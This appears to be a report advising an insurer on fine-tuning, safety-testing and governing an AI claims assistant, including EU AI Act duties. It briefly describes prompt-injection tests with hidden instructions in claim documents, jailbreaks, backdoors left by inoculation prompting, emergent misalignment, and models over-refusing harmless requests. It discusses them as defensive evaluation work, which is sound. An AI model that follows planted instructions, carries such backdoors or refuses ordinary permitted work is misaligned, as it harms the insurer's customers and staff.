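A company can repeat the developer's safety training on a small scale by adding harmful requests paired with refusals to its fine-tuning data. If these pairs make up 5% of the examples, a batch of 64 contains about three of them.

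Developers rarely publish the safety data they used, but a company can make a substitute. *GR-SAP* (2026) describes giving the original model a set of requests, recording its answers and mixing them into the new training data, so that the model is also trained on refusals in its own words. Someone still has to check the recorded answers, because the original model will have complied with some harmful requests.

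Safety examples work well against accidental damage but poorly against openly harmful data. In Hu and colleagues' tests, safety examples reduced harmful compliance from 75% to 8% when the training set contained the obedience examples, but only from 98% to 93% when it contained openly harmful ones. *LSSF* (2026) also reports that safety examples help little when the training data includes harmful examples.

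The main drawback is over-refusal. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety examples during training on mathematics problems and found that safer models generally refused more harmless requests. A few examples from a good safety dataset helped a lot, but adding more sometimes made the model less safe, possibly because it had learned only a narrow set of dangers.

Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the safety training data reduces unnecessary refusals. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights refused 32–36% of ordinary harmless requests after training only on difficult harmful prompts. When the training data included an equal number of harmless look-alikes, it refused 14–17%. The jailbreak success rate was 3.0 to 4.8 percentage points higher with the look-alikes, but still well below the original model's. *Data-Efficient LLM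 Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) also reports the best balance with equal numbers, 1,200 of each.

The harmless look-alikes of forbidden requests have to match the company's own subject. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), researchers taught two models to refuse certain political requests, then added a harmless look-alike for each one. Wrongful refusals of similar harmless requests fell by 48 and 53 percentage points, while correct refusals fell by only 3 and 4. Yet results on XSTest, a general set of alarming but harmless prompts, hardly changed. The refusals should also give reasons, since explanations worked better than stock phrases in *Refuse without Refusal* at every dataset size up to 2,048 examples.

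### Inoculation against unwanted traits

Safety examples teach refusals, but they may not stop a model from picking up a bad habit such as giving wrong advice. If a company can't remove the flawed examples, it can try inoculation prompting. The company adds an instruction such as "You reject valid claims" to each example during training, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The instruction already makes the bad answers probable, so training should change the weights less. Betley and colleagues found a similar effect with insecure code, where training on examples that explicitly requested flawed code prevented broad misalignment.

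*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that adding a single instruction reduced unwanted side effects. A second 2025 paper with the same title found that the method works better when the instruction draws out the bad behaviour more strongly in the original model. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one developer used this method to cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning.

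The method can leave a backdoor, because a later prompt that resembles the instruction, or even negates it, may bring the behaviour back. It also fails if the original model refuses to show the behaviour. Riché and colleagues therefore put the bad trait in a temporary adapter, hold that adapter fixed while a second one learns the task, and discard the first. Across nine experiments this left fewer backdoors, but the results varied too much to establish how much better the approach is overall. The insurer can avoid these problems by deleting letters with wrong advice.

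### Limiting how far the weights can move

A company can also restrict the training itself. Kim and colleagues compared several methods by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the Dolly dataset. The model is old, but using the same set-up for each method makes the trade-offs easy to see. The last column is a score from 1 to 10 for following instructions.

| Method | Harmful compliance | Quality |
|---|---|---|
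| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 16.0% | 4.46 |
| Penalty for any change to the weights | 14.4% | 3.81 |
| Better training settings | 4.6% | 4.89 |
| Mixed-in safety examples | 4.8% | 4.30 |
| Removing the part of each adjustment that conflicts with safety examples | 0.6% | 3.81 |
| Running average of the weights | 2.7% | 4.33 |

The general penalty was the worst choice, since it hindered learning and barely protected refusals. The running average smooths out sudden shifts and needs no safety data, but its strength is hard to set. The paper gives 0.1 as the fixed setting in one place and 0.25 as the best in another. At 0.4, harmful compliance reached zero but quality fell to 3.29. The running average also gave Qwen2.5-3B little protection against jailbreaks, which still succeeded 70.6% of the time.

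SafeLoRA is a popular method for modifying an adapter after training. It finds the directions that matter for safety by subtracting the pre-trained model's weights from those of the safety-trained model. Where the adapter's changes depart too far from these directions, SafeLoRA keeps only the part that lies along them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues got mixed results. In Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, SafeLoRA cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2%, while accuracy fell only from 68.5% to 67.8%. On science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version increased harmful answers from 3.6% to 6.7% and reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 69.9%.

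SaLoRA, a related method, preserves safety much better when the training data is harmless. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a Llama model with 3 billion weights refused 99% of harmful requests after harmless training with SaLoRA. When 5% of the examples were openly harmful, attacks succeeded 84% of the time, compared with at least 94% for ordinary LoRA. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) found that restricting only the first words of an answer kept models safe but substantially reduced their performance on mathematics.

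### Repair after training

The easiest repair is to move the model partway back to its original weights. When Kim and colleagues averaged a fine-tuned model equally with the original, compliance with harmful requests fell below 3% and quality stayed fairly steady. With LoRA, this takes seconds and needs no data. The average of W and W + BA is W + ½BA, so the only step is to multiply the adapter by one half.

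A short round of safety training can also work. Guo and colleagues succeeded with ten examples. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* offers a possible reason: fine-tuning shifts safe behaviour to less influential parts of the model rather than erasing it.

Latif and colleagues reversed a loss of safety in VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, using only 30 training prompts, half of them harmful. Their method, ESPG, makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model in each round and scores their answers. It then moves the model's weights towards those of the better copies while pulling them back towards their original values. Unsafe output fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, close to the 10.5% of the model from which VibeThinker was made. Accuracy in mathematics fell from 93.0% to 92.5%.

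The repair needed 90,000 generated answers, and the evidence comes from a single run. The same AI model did the scoring in both training and the final test, so part of the gain could reflect that model's preferences. The researchers also didn't measure whether the repaired model refused more harmless requests.

### Training that makes a model safer

Fine-tuning can also make a model safer, sometimes as a side effect. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 27.0% of requests before it was trained on mathematics and to 8.5% afterwards.

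Deliberate safety training is more dependable. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes how the company trained two of NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, it used FORTRESS, its own test of 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless look-alikes. Lower scores are better.

| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, reasoning on | Adversarial risk score | Over-refusal |
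|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8 | 8.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8 | No increase |
| After further training on preferred answers | 15.3 | 12.5% |

Almost half of the improvement therefore came without extra refusals. A company that receives many legitimate questions that sound alarming might reasonably stop after the first stage. Accuracy on a graduate-level science test did not drop. Reasoning made this model much safer. With reasoning off, its risk score before training was 56.4. Reasoning made Qwen3 less safe, so a company should test a model in the mode it plans to use.

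The second result is more relevant to an insurer. Nemotron 3.5 Bolt at first declined only 8% of requests to profile people unlawfully, for example by guessing which job candidates were foreign-born. After reinforcement learning, it declined 59% and still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions of the same tasks. It also declined 54% of profiling requests in two areas left out of the training data. The computing cost about $186, not including the work of writing and checking the tasks.

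Scale AI sells this kind of training and data and designed both tests, so its results need outside confirmation. The trained Bolt model also complied with about four in ten profiling requests. Even so, the results are good evidence that a modest amount of well-designed training can strengthen refusals that the developer left weak.

### What survives the next round of training

Most of these measures protect only the training run in which a company uses them. For example, using a low learning rate in one run does not protect the model if the company later trains it again at a high rate. Further training can also weaken refusals that came from examples mixed into the training data or from a later repair.

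Some developers try to build lasting protection into the original model. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes two such methods, RepNoise and TAR, and warns that a single overall score can hide the kinds of harm a defence fails to stop. Freezing the parts of a model that seem most important for safety does not generally prevent later attacks, according to *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026). The same paper describes SafeAnchor, which is meant for repeated training and updates its safety limits after each round. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that there is not yet a reliable way to certify that a model remains safe after merging, compression or further fine-tuning.

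The cleaned letters, the safety examples and the record of good settings do carry over. The insurer should keep them and train each new adapter from the original base model, so that damage from earlier rounds doesn't accumulate.

### A training recipe for version C

The insurer has 15,000 cleaned letters and servers that can run a model with 8 billion weights. The numbers below are starting points for its first trials and have not been proven optimal.

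| Setting | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Two instruct models with about 8 billion weights, each tried on 1,000 letters | Refusal rates before training don't predict how well refusals last |
| Letters | All 15,000, without wrong advice or fraud material | Safety examples can't make up for openly harmful data |
| Refusals | 800 harmful requests, half about insurance fraud, with refusals that give reasons | About 5% of the mix, weighted towards the likeliest misuse |
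| Look-alikes | 800 harmless twins, with normal answers | Limits over-refusal on the insurer's own subjects |
| Method | LoRA at rank 16 on all seven grids in each layer | Enough capacity for the letters, less damage than full training, and easy to weaken or discard |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵, with a second trial at 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Higher rates risk more damage, and a rate that is too low may not teach the style |
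| Batch size | 64 | Steadier adjustments, with about three refusals in each batch |
| Length | Two passes, or about 520 adjustments, saving a copy every 50 | Limits memorisation and lets the insurer choose an earlier copy |
| Repetition | Three runs with different random seeds | Identical settings have produced results up to 26 points apart |
| Limits on the weights | None at first | SafeLoRA and similar methods give uneven results, and weakening the adapter is simpler |

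A harmful request in the fine-tuning data might ask for an invoice for a repair that never took place. The matching harmless request would ask for a letter requesting the invoice for a repair that did take place. The original model can draft the answers to both, and staff should check them.

Suppose harmful compliance rises from 1% to 9%, and handlers accept 90% of the drafts without edits. The insurer should first try the adapter at three-quarters and half strength. If half strength brings harmful compliance down to 3% and handlers still accept 87% of the drafts, that is a good trade-off for an internal tool. If the drafts lose their style instead, the insurer can score all 15,000 training letters with SQSD, remove the riskiest tenth and train again. If that fails too, the insurer should return to the unchanged model with a page of style rules, which would at least keep the original refusals.

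## Testing before release and after every change

After training, the insurer has several copies of version C that may differ by only a few percentage points in how often they comply with harmful requests. The insurer needs a test that is large enough to detect such differences and designed so that the insurer can identify their causes. A bad answer could come from the base model, the insurer's own training or the software around the model.

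### A test plan

The insurer should send the same requests to the base model, the fine-tuned model and the complete system, which adds the standing instruction, retrieved documents, filters and any tools. If the base and fine-tuned models run with identical instructions and settings, any difference beyond chance comes from fine-tuning. Any further change in the complete system comes from what was added around the model. Testing the complete system with the base model in place of the fine-tuned one is also useful, because it shows whether fine-tuning was worth the effort and gives the insurer a tested version to fall back on.

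| Test | Material | What counts as a failure | Where to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 300 past claims, 50 of them with a fact missing | A handler would have to correct the draft, or the draft hides the gap | Everywhere |
| Harmful compliance | 600 harmful requests, half about insurance fraud | The answer gives the help requested | Everywhere |
| Over-refusal | 600 legitimate twins of those requests | The model declines | Everywhere |
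| Prompt injection | 100 claim documents, each with ten versions of a hidden instruction | The answer or action follows the hidden instruction | Everywhere; in the complete system, through normal retrieval |
| Leakage | Invented phone numbers planted in the training letters and in documents the tester may not open | The model reproduces a whole number | Training letters: base and fine-tuned models. Documents: complete system |
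| Tool misuse | 200 tasks on a test copy of the payment system | A wrong payee or amount, or a call nobody asked for | Everywhere, with the same tools |

Version C has no tools yet, so for now the last row applies only to version B.

The legitimate twins are newly written, harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, like those the insurer used in training. If a harmful request is for instructions on staging a rear-end collision, its twin is a question about which signs of a staged collision a claims handler should look for. Without the twins, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score.

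Scale AI ran three tests on NVIDIA's Nemotron models that an insurer could copy. The first checks whether a model flags a missing fact. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning did so 86% of the time with reasoning on and 37% with it off. The second changes only a name, a personal trait or a school in a file and checks whether the model's decision changes. The third plants instructions meant to make a model write far more than necessary, which costs money without stealing anything. Nemotron 3.5 Bolt ignored 47% of these instructions before safety training and 93% afterwards.

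None of the test requests may appear in the training data, which includes the 800 harmful requests in the insurer's safety examples. The insurer should write down its limits before it sees any results, because people easily find reasons to accept a model that took weeks to train.

### What an unchanged integration can skip

For versions A and B, the insurer doesn't need to compare the model before and after training or test whether the letters can be extracted, because the letters aren't in the weights. It can also rely on the developer's published results for general ability, broad misuse such as help with weapons, and resistance to ordinary jailbreaks, but only if those results cover the same model version, reasoning mode and filters that the insurer uses. A company that downloads an open-weight model can't rely on results that the developer got with a filter the company hasn't installed.

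The insurer can't skip any test whose outcome depends on its own material. No developer has measured how well the model reads the insurer's policies or whether it refuses ordinary questions about arson. The insurer also needs to test for harmful compliance with its documents in the input, because in *RAG-Safety-Bench* harmful compliance rose when the documents contained the answer. The results of injection and tool misuse tests depend on the insurer's permissions and limits. The leakage test takes a different form, in which the insurer puts an invented number in a medical report, logs in as a motor claims handler who isn't allowed to open the report, and tries to extract the number.

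NVIDIA's *Can You Audit an AI Model for Security Vulnerabilities?* similarly advises companies to check prompts, retrieval sources, guardrails and deployment controls as well as the model, though it also promotes garak, NVIDIA's own scanner.

### How many requests a test needs

Suppose the base model complies with 2% of harmful requests and the insurer wants to know if training has raised this to 5%. The number of requests for each model is

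n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.05,

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009 ≈ 585.

The difference in the bottom line is squared, so small changes are expensive to detect.

| Change to detect | Requests per model |
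|---|---|
| Harmful compliance from 2% to 10% | About 135 |
| Harmful compliance from 2% to 5% | About 585 |
| Harmful compliance from 2% to 3% | About 3,820 |
| Over-refusal from 8% to 12.5% | About 710 |

The last row shows the rise Scale AI reported for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. A test with 500 harmless look-alikes, the number Scale AI used, would detect a rise of that size only about 65% of the time.

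The formula treats the two sets of results as unrelated, but both models answer the same requests, so the insurer can use a paired test (McNemar's test), which counts only the requests where the verdicts differ. If the fine-tuned model newly complies with 3.5% of the requests and newly refuses 0.5%, about 350 requests are enough. But the insurer can't know in advance how much the models' failures will overlap, and if they are unrelated, the paired test needs as many requests as the formula gives, so 600 is a sensible number. With the 300 fraud requests among them, the insurer can reliably detect only a larger rise, from 2% to about 6.6%.

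A model that passes every test can still fail in use. A model that fails on 1% of requests has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of handling 300 requests without a failure. A test of 300 requests with no failures therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a failure.

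Companies often mistake "no significant difference" for "no difference". Suppose the insurer tests both models on only 200 requests, and the base model complies with four while the fine-tuned model complies with nine. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a change in the compliance rate between a fall of one percentage point and a rise of six. The insurer should decide whether a six-point rise would be acceptable.

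Choosing the copy with the lowest measured rate can also make that rate misleadingly low. If ten copies all have a true rate of 5% and chance affects each one separately, the lowest rate measured on 300 requests will typically be about 3%. The insurer should choose a copy using one set of requests and then measure its rate on a fresh set.

### Testing the exact model

These calculations account for chance in the choice of requests but not in training. Each run of the same recipe produces a different model because some things are random, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of the adapter. Cao and colleagues trained 40 combinations of model and dataset with LoRA, and in four of them, whether harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points depended on the random seed.

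Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied this instability in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly with five seeds each, saved a copy after every pass through the data, and tested the copies on 440 harmful requests. After four passes through Dolly, one Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests and another, trained with a different seed, fulfilled 82%.

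The score can also change between runs on the same model. Fraser and colleagues ran the whole test five times on one model and got different results each time, and the results varied more after fine-tuning than before. This happens because of how the software picks tokens. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most probable one, and at zero it always picks the most probable. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which covers 876 harmful prompts and four models, the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B switched between refusing and complying rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

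It is harder to predict whether a higher temperature makes a model less safe. A higher temperature raised the average harmfulness of the Llama models that Fraser and colleagues trained but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. In *The Instability of Safety*, compliance was lowest at temperature 1, perhaps because the answers had become less coherent. The insurer should test at the temperature it will use and send each request several times if its budget allows. Sending 120 requests five times each shows how consistently the model responds to those 120 but little about how it would respond to others, so repeats don't replace new requests.

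Changes made after training can also affect a model's safety. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments in which stronger compression made a model less safe. The insurer should therefore test the compressed model with the adapter at its final strength, record the hash of every file, and release only files whose hashes match. To test the released model rather than a trial copy for leaks, it can leave a few invented phone numbers that belong to nobody in the final training set.

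### Errors by automated judges

The harmful requests and their twins produce 4,800 answers across the four runs, so most companies would have another AI model judge them. In Cao and colleagues' tests, two such judges agreed on nearly every answer from the LoRA models. But agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy, because both judges can make the same mistakes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four specialised safety judges on 6,642 human-labelled answers from four models, mostly under jailbreak attacks. On a balanced set, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges did only slightly better than chance. On some kinds of request, they were almost unanimous but wrong. The paper recommends multiplying a reported attack success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that really are harmful.

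That result understates how accurate automated judges would be in an ordinary test. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But the result also shows that a flag can be weak evidence of harm, since people rated only 1,437 of the flagged answers as harmful, fewer than a quarter.

Judges can raise false alarms or miss violations. When people checked 500 verdicts for *SARSteer* (2025), they found 43 false alarms and three misses. In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused and then added something harmless, such as advice on prevention. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, three of the judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while another did the opposite. One judge's safety filter also blocked it from assessing many of the worst answers.

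Even a fairly good judge can distort a low rate. If it catches a share s of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the others, a true rate r appears as

q = s × r + f × (1 − r).

With s = 90% and f = 3%, a true rate of 2% is measured as 4.7% and a true rate of 5% as 7.4%. The false alarms inflate both rates and add noise, so the insurer would need about 1,300 requests per model, instead of 585, to detect the rise from 2% to 5%.

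Staff can remove the false alarms by reading every flagged answer. On 600 harmful requests, such a judge would flag about 28 answers from the base model and 44 from the fine-tuned one. At two minutes each, staff can read them in under two and a half hours. Without the false alarms, about 650 requests are enough. To estimate how many harmful answers the judge misses, the insurer can add 100 answers that staff know to be harmful and count how many the judge flags.

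Staff should also grade how harmful each answer is, because a compliance rate doesn't measure severity. Fraser and colleagues measured the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech. As training went on, a Mistral model's answers became more toxic on average and more varied. A Llama model fulfilled more requests, but the toxicity of its answers changed much less. One answer that counted as compliance was essentially harmless.

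AI judges do worst on the kind of text insurers produce. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six general AI models as judges on about 350 requests. The judges were fairly reliable on violence and other obvious harm, but unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of that advice unsafe on the grounds that an AI shouldn't give it at all, while the other judges mostly accepted it.

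An automated judge can also look consistent without being useful. When the researchers translated the regulated advice into five languages, one judge gave the same safety verdict 98.7% of the time. But it gave almost every answer the same verdict, so its agreement corrected for chance was only 0.09, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before the insurer trusts any automated judge of advice about policies and claims, experienced handlers should write the marking rules and judge a few hundred answers themselves.

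### Model Risk Bench

Companies don't have to write every test themselves. On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA announced Model Risk Bench, a framework for finding and reducing the risks of AI models, with contributions from Microsoft and other partners. It builds on the guidance from NVIDIA and Microsoft that Scovetta announced in October. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes Model Risk Bench as an open suite that groups the risks into categories, with tests for each. Where no public test existed, Scale AI built one with both harmful requests and matching legitimate ones.

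The suite also includes methods for training a model against a specific weakness, according to IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company then repeats the tests to see if the training worked. Cisco contributed models and tools for code security, content safety, checking tool calls, protecting personal information and tracing where a model came from. Goodfire, which studies the inside of AI models, is working with NVIDIA on software that looks for harmful intent in a model's internal state. This could be especially useful for fine-tuned models, because the probes that Cao and colleagues used could still detect harmful requests after refusals had weakened.

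The insurer could use Model Risk Bench to compare base models for version C, because it would run the same tests on every candidate. It is less suitable for the final decision, because a public suite can't contain the insurer's policies or its handlers' usual questions, and developers can train their models to do well on public tests. NVIDIA also develops open models and benefits when companies feel safe using them.

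### Updates and retirement of hosted models

An outside host can change a system that the company hasn't touched. Many hosts offer a model under both a general name, which they can point to a newer version, and a dated name, which stays with one version. The insurer should use the dated name so that it decides when to switch versions, though the host may still change its filters.

Providers eventually retire every model version. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, such as those for chat or coding, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models. Suppose the insurer needs two weeks to test a replacement, six to adjust its prompts and four to run both models side by side. Those 12 weeks fit easily into six months and barely into three, but not into two weeks, so the insurer shouldn't build version B on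 a preview model.

A model's retirement is harder on companies that have fine-tuned it. On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and two older models on 23 October. It recommended newer base models as replacements, such as GPT-5.4 mini for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Because OpenAI's training service was closing, many of these customers had to reproduce the trained behaviour with prompts or train a model elsewhere. Either way, a company should run its full test set on the old model and save the answers before the shutdown date, because it can't run the old model afterwards to compare it with the replacement.

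Companies also need to keep their tests and prompts in their own files, outside the host's platform, so that they can test a model from any host. OpenAI scheduled both its Evals platform, where customers built and ran tests, and its storage of customers' prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026.

### A fixed model on the company's own servers

Version C's weights stay the same until the insurer replaces them, so test results remain valid for longer, but the model misses later safety improvements. Anthropic's Opus 5, for example, resisted injection better than Opus 4.8, which was only two months older. Attackers can also keep looking for new weaknesses in the unchanged model.

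The insurer can install a better filter or tighten a permission at any time without retraining the model. If it switches to a better base model, it has to train again, because an adapter is made for one particular set of weights and won't work properly on another. Twice a year, the insurer could run its test plan on a newer, unchanged open-weight model of similar size, given a page of style rules. If handlers accept its drafts about as often as version C's, the insurer can retire version C and stop maintaining a trained model.

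### When to test again

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new training run, even with the same data and settings | Everything |
| Merging, compressing or weakening the adapter | Everything except tool misuse, unless the system has tools |
| A new model version from the host | Everything the insurer tested before the first release |
| A new standing instruction | Task quality, harmful compliance, over-refusal, injection |
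| A new source of documents | Task quality, harmful compliance, injection, leakage |
| A new tool or a higher payment limit | Injection, tool misuse |
| A new filter or fallback model | Harmful compliance, over-refusal, injection |
| A new group of users | Everything, with that group's access rights |

A new source of documents, such as claimants' emails in version A, is the easiest of these changes to overlook, so whoever manages the document store should have to request a test before adding one.

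The insurer also needs a regular check for unannounced changes. Suppose it sends 200 harmful requests every month to a system that normally complies with 2%, and investigates if ten or more succeed. A false alarm would occur in fewer than 1% of months. The check would catch a rise to 8% about 96% of the time but a rise to 5% only about half the time, so it can't replace the full plan. Live use may also provide warnings, such as handlers correcting more drafts, the software blocking more tool calls, or more complaints about one kind of letter.

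### Rolling back after an incident

Rolling back means returning to an earlier version that passed its tests. The insurer should store each release's model files, adapter, standing instruction, filter settings and tool permissions together, because an old adapter may behave differently with a new instruction. It should also practise rolling back, so that it knows how long the switch takes before it needs to do it urgently.

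Some events should trigger a rollback or a shutdown without a meeting:

- The system makes a payment because of an instruction in a document.
- One customer's details appear in another customer's letter.
- A repeat of the full test shows harmful compliance above the limit that the insurer set before release.

The insurer should first switch off whatever can do more damage, usually the payment tool, and save the logs. It can then send the request that caused the incident to the base model, the fine-tuned model and the complete system, several times each. If the base model passes but the other two fail, fine-tuning is the likely cause, and the insurer can remove the adapter or return to an earlier one. If the base model fails as well, an older adapter won't help. If only the complete system fails, the cause is probably a document, a permission or a filter. Restoring last month's model would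 leave a poisoned estimate in the store, where it could cause the same failure when another handler opens the claim.

Before the system returns to use, the insurer should add the request and several variations of it to the test set and repeat the tests that match the repair. If the model is hosted, the insurer may be unable to roll back, because the host may have retired the previous version. The insurer therefore needs a second model that has already passed the same tests, or a way for handlers to work without the assistant until the repair is ready.

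## Legal and contractual responsibilities

A company is responsible for the system it builds even if it leaves the model's weights unchanged, and fine-tuning rarely makes it the model's legal provider. Its obligations under EU law depend mostly on what the system is for. If the British insurer also sells policies in Ireland, the EU AI Act covers that part of its business because people in the EU receive the assistant's output, even if the server is in London.

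The Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose model, such as Llama or GPT, can do many kinds of task. A system is the working product built around a model, including its instructions, documents and tools. Most duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a model or system (or has someone develop it) and supplies it under its own name. A party that starts using a system it has developed is also a provider. An organisation that uses a system in its work is a deployer and has lighter duties. The insurer can therefore be both the provider and the deployer of its claims system, while Meta or OpenAI remains the provider of the model.

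### Becoming the provider of a model

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The sign of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. In an FAQ, the Commission says it expects companies to cross this threshold only "in exceptional circumstances".

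The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × weights × tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make its prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. One pass through the insurer's original 20,000 letters, or 10 million tokens, takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

If a company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines set a fallback threshold, which for a model without systemic risk is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations. That is some 70,000 times the compute of the insurer's run, and the insurer would need to train on about 1.4 billion letters to reach it. The insurer's full recipe, with safety examples, two passes and three random seeds, comes to about 50 million tokens. Even if the three runs counted as one, the threshold would be some 14,000 times their combined compute. LoRA skips part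 of the calculation, so the insurer's actual compute is lower still.

The fallback can be stricter than the main threshold. Thomson Reuters trained a Qwen model on 200 billion tokens. For a model with 32 billion weights, a run of that length would take 3.8 × 10²² operations, slightly above the fallback. But if the developer had originally trained the model on 36 trillion tokens, the same run would use only one-sixtieth of the main threshold, which is a third of the original compute. A company with a large training project should therefore try to estimate the original compute before using the fallback.

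Compute is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) argues that modifications that use little compute can substantially alter a model's risks, and that companies may struggle to measure the compute they use. The experiments on refusals support the first point, since 1,600 harmless examples were enough to weaken refusals in most of the models in one large test. The Commission set the high threshold so that companies could build on existing models without taking on a model developer's duties each time.

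That is a sensible way to decide who writes a model's technical documentation, but it leaves a safety gap. If version C complied with 40% of harmful requests after fine-tuning, it would hardly have gained a new capability, and the Act would not specifically require the insurer to measure the change unless the system were high-risk. Insurance supervision partly fills this gap. In an August 2025 opinion based on existing insurance law, EIOPA set out how it expects insurers to govern AI systems that are not high-risk.

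The compute threshold is also only an indication, and the guidelines don't bind the courts. Endal and colleagues describe a cautious approach, in which a company documents every modification in case the provider's duties apply. This adds little work for the insurer, which already needs a record of its data, settings, file hashes and test results.

If a company crosses the threshold, its duties normally cover only the modification. It has to document what it changed and which new training data it used. For a model with systemic risk, however, the 2025 draft of the guidelines would require a modifier that became the provider to assess the systemic risks again, according to MHC's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. Under the draft, a company that only integrated a model would have just the duties that apply to AI systems.

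A company that uses a model only in-house may still have a model provider's duties. The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) gives companies a similar warning. Version C avoids a provider's duties because its training run is small, and the insurer shouldn't rely on only its own staff using the model.

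Enforcement has so far concentrated on large developers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to the market and fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

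The Act requires model providers to give companies that build on their models, such as the insurer, a description of the intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and training data. However, it exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk. The insurer may therefore have a right to this information about the hosted model in version A but not about the open-weight model in version C, where it needs the information more.

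### Becoming the provider of a high-risk system

The Act's strictest rules for systems apply to uses that it classes as high-risk, including recruitment, education and some kinds of insurance. Under Article 25, a company takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
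- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system, such as a general-purpose assistant, so that it becomes high-risk.

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act without changing a model's weights. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that sends CVs to a general-purpose system with a prompt template and gets back a ranked shortlist of applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system.

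In Schnurr's next example, a company gives all its employees a general assistant, and some human resources staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates, although they still rank the candidates themselves. It is unclear whether this is close enough to recruitment to count as a high-risk use. If it is, many companies could become providers of high-risk systems because of how a few employees use the assistant. Schnurr warns against such a low threshold. The concern is reasonable, although Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which supported the series that includes the paper, would all benefit from a higher one.

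A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). It must also either affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose assessed. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants, then uses it to judge its own employees for promotion and adds video analysis. That is probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether retraining the system on the past year's applications or lowering the score needed to reach the shortlist would count.

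Even a company that changes nothing itself can face the question of whether its system has been substantially modified, because its supplier may replace the underlying model with a newer version. Changes anticipated in the original assessment don't count as substantial, so the provider of a high-risk system should describe planned retraining and model replacements there, with limits on how much performance may change.

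For insurers, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. It doesn't mention claims, or home and motor insurance, so versions A, B and C are not high-risk as the insurer plans to use them. A different use could make them high-risk even if their weights stayed the same. Version A could become high-risk if underwriters asked it what to charge a particular person for health cover. Any of the versions could become high-risk if managers used the assistant to rate handlers' performance, because the list also includes monitoring and evaluating workers.

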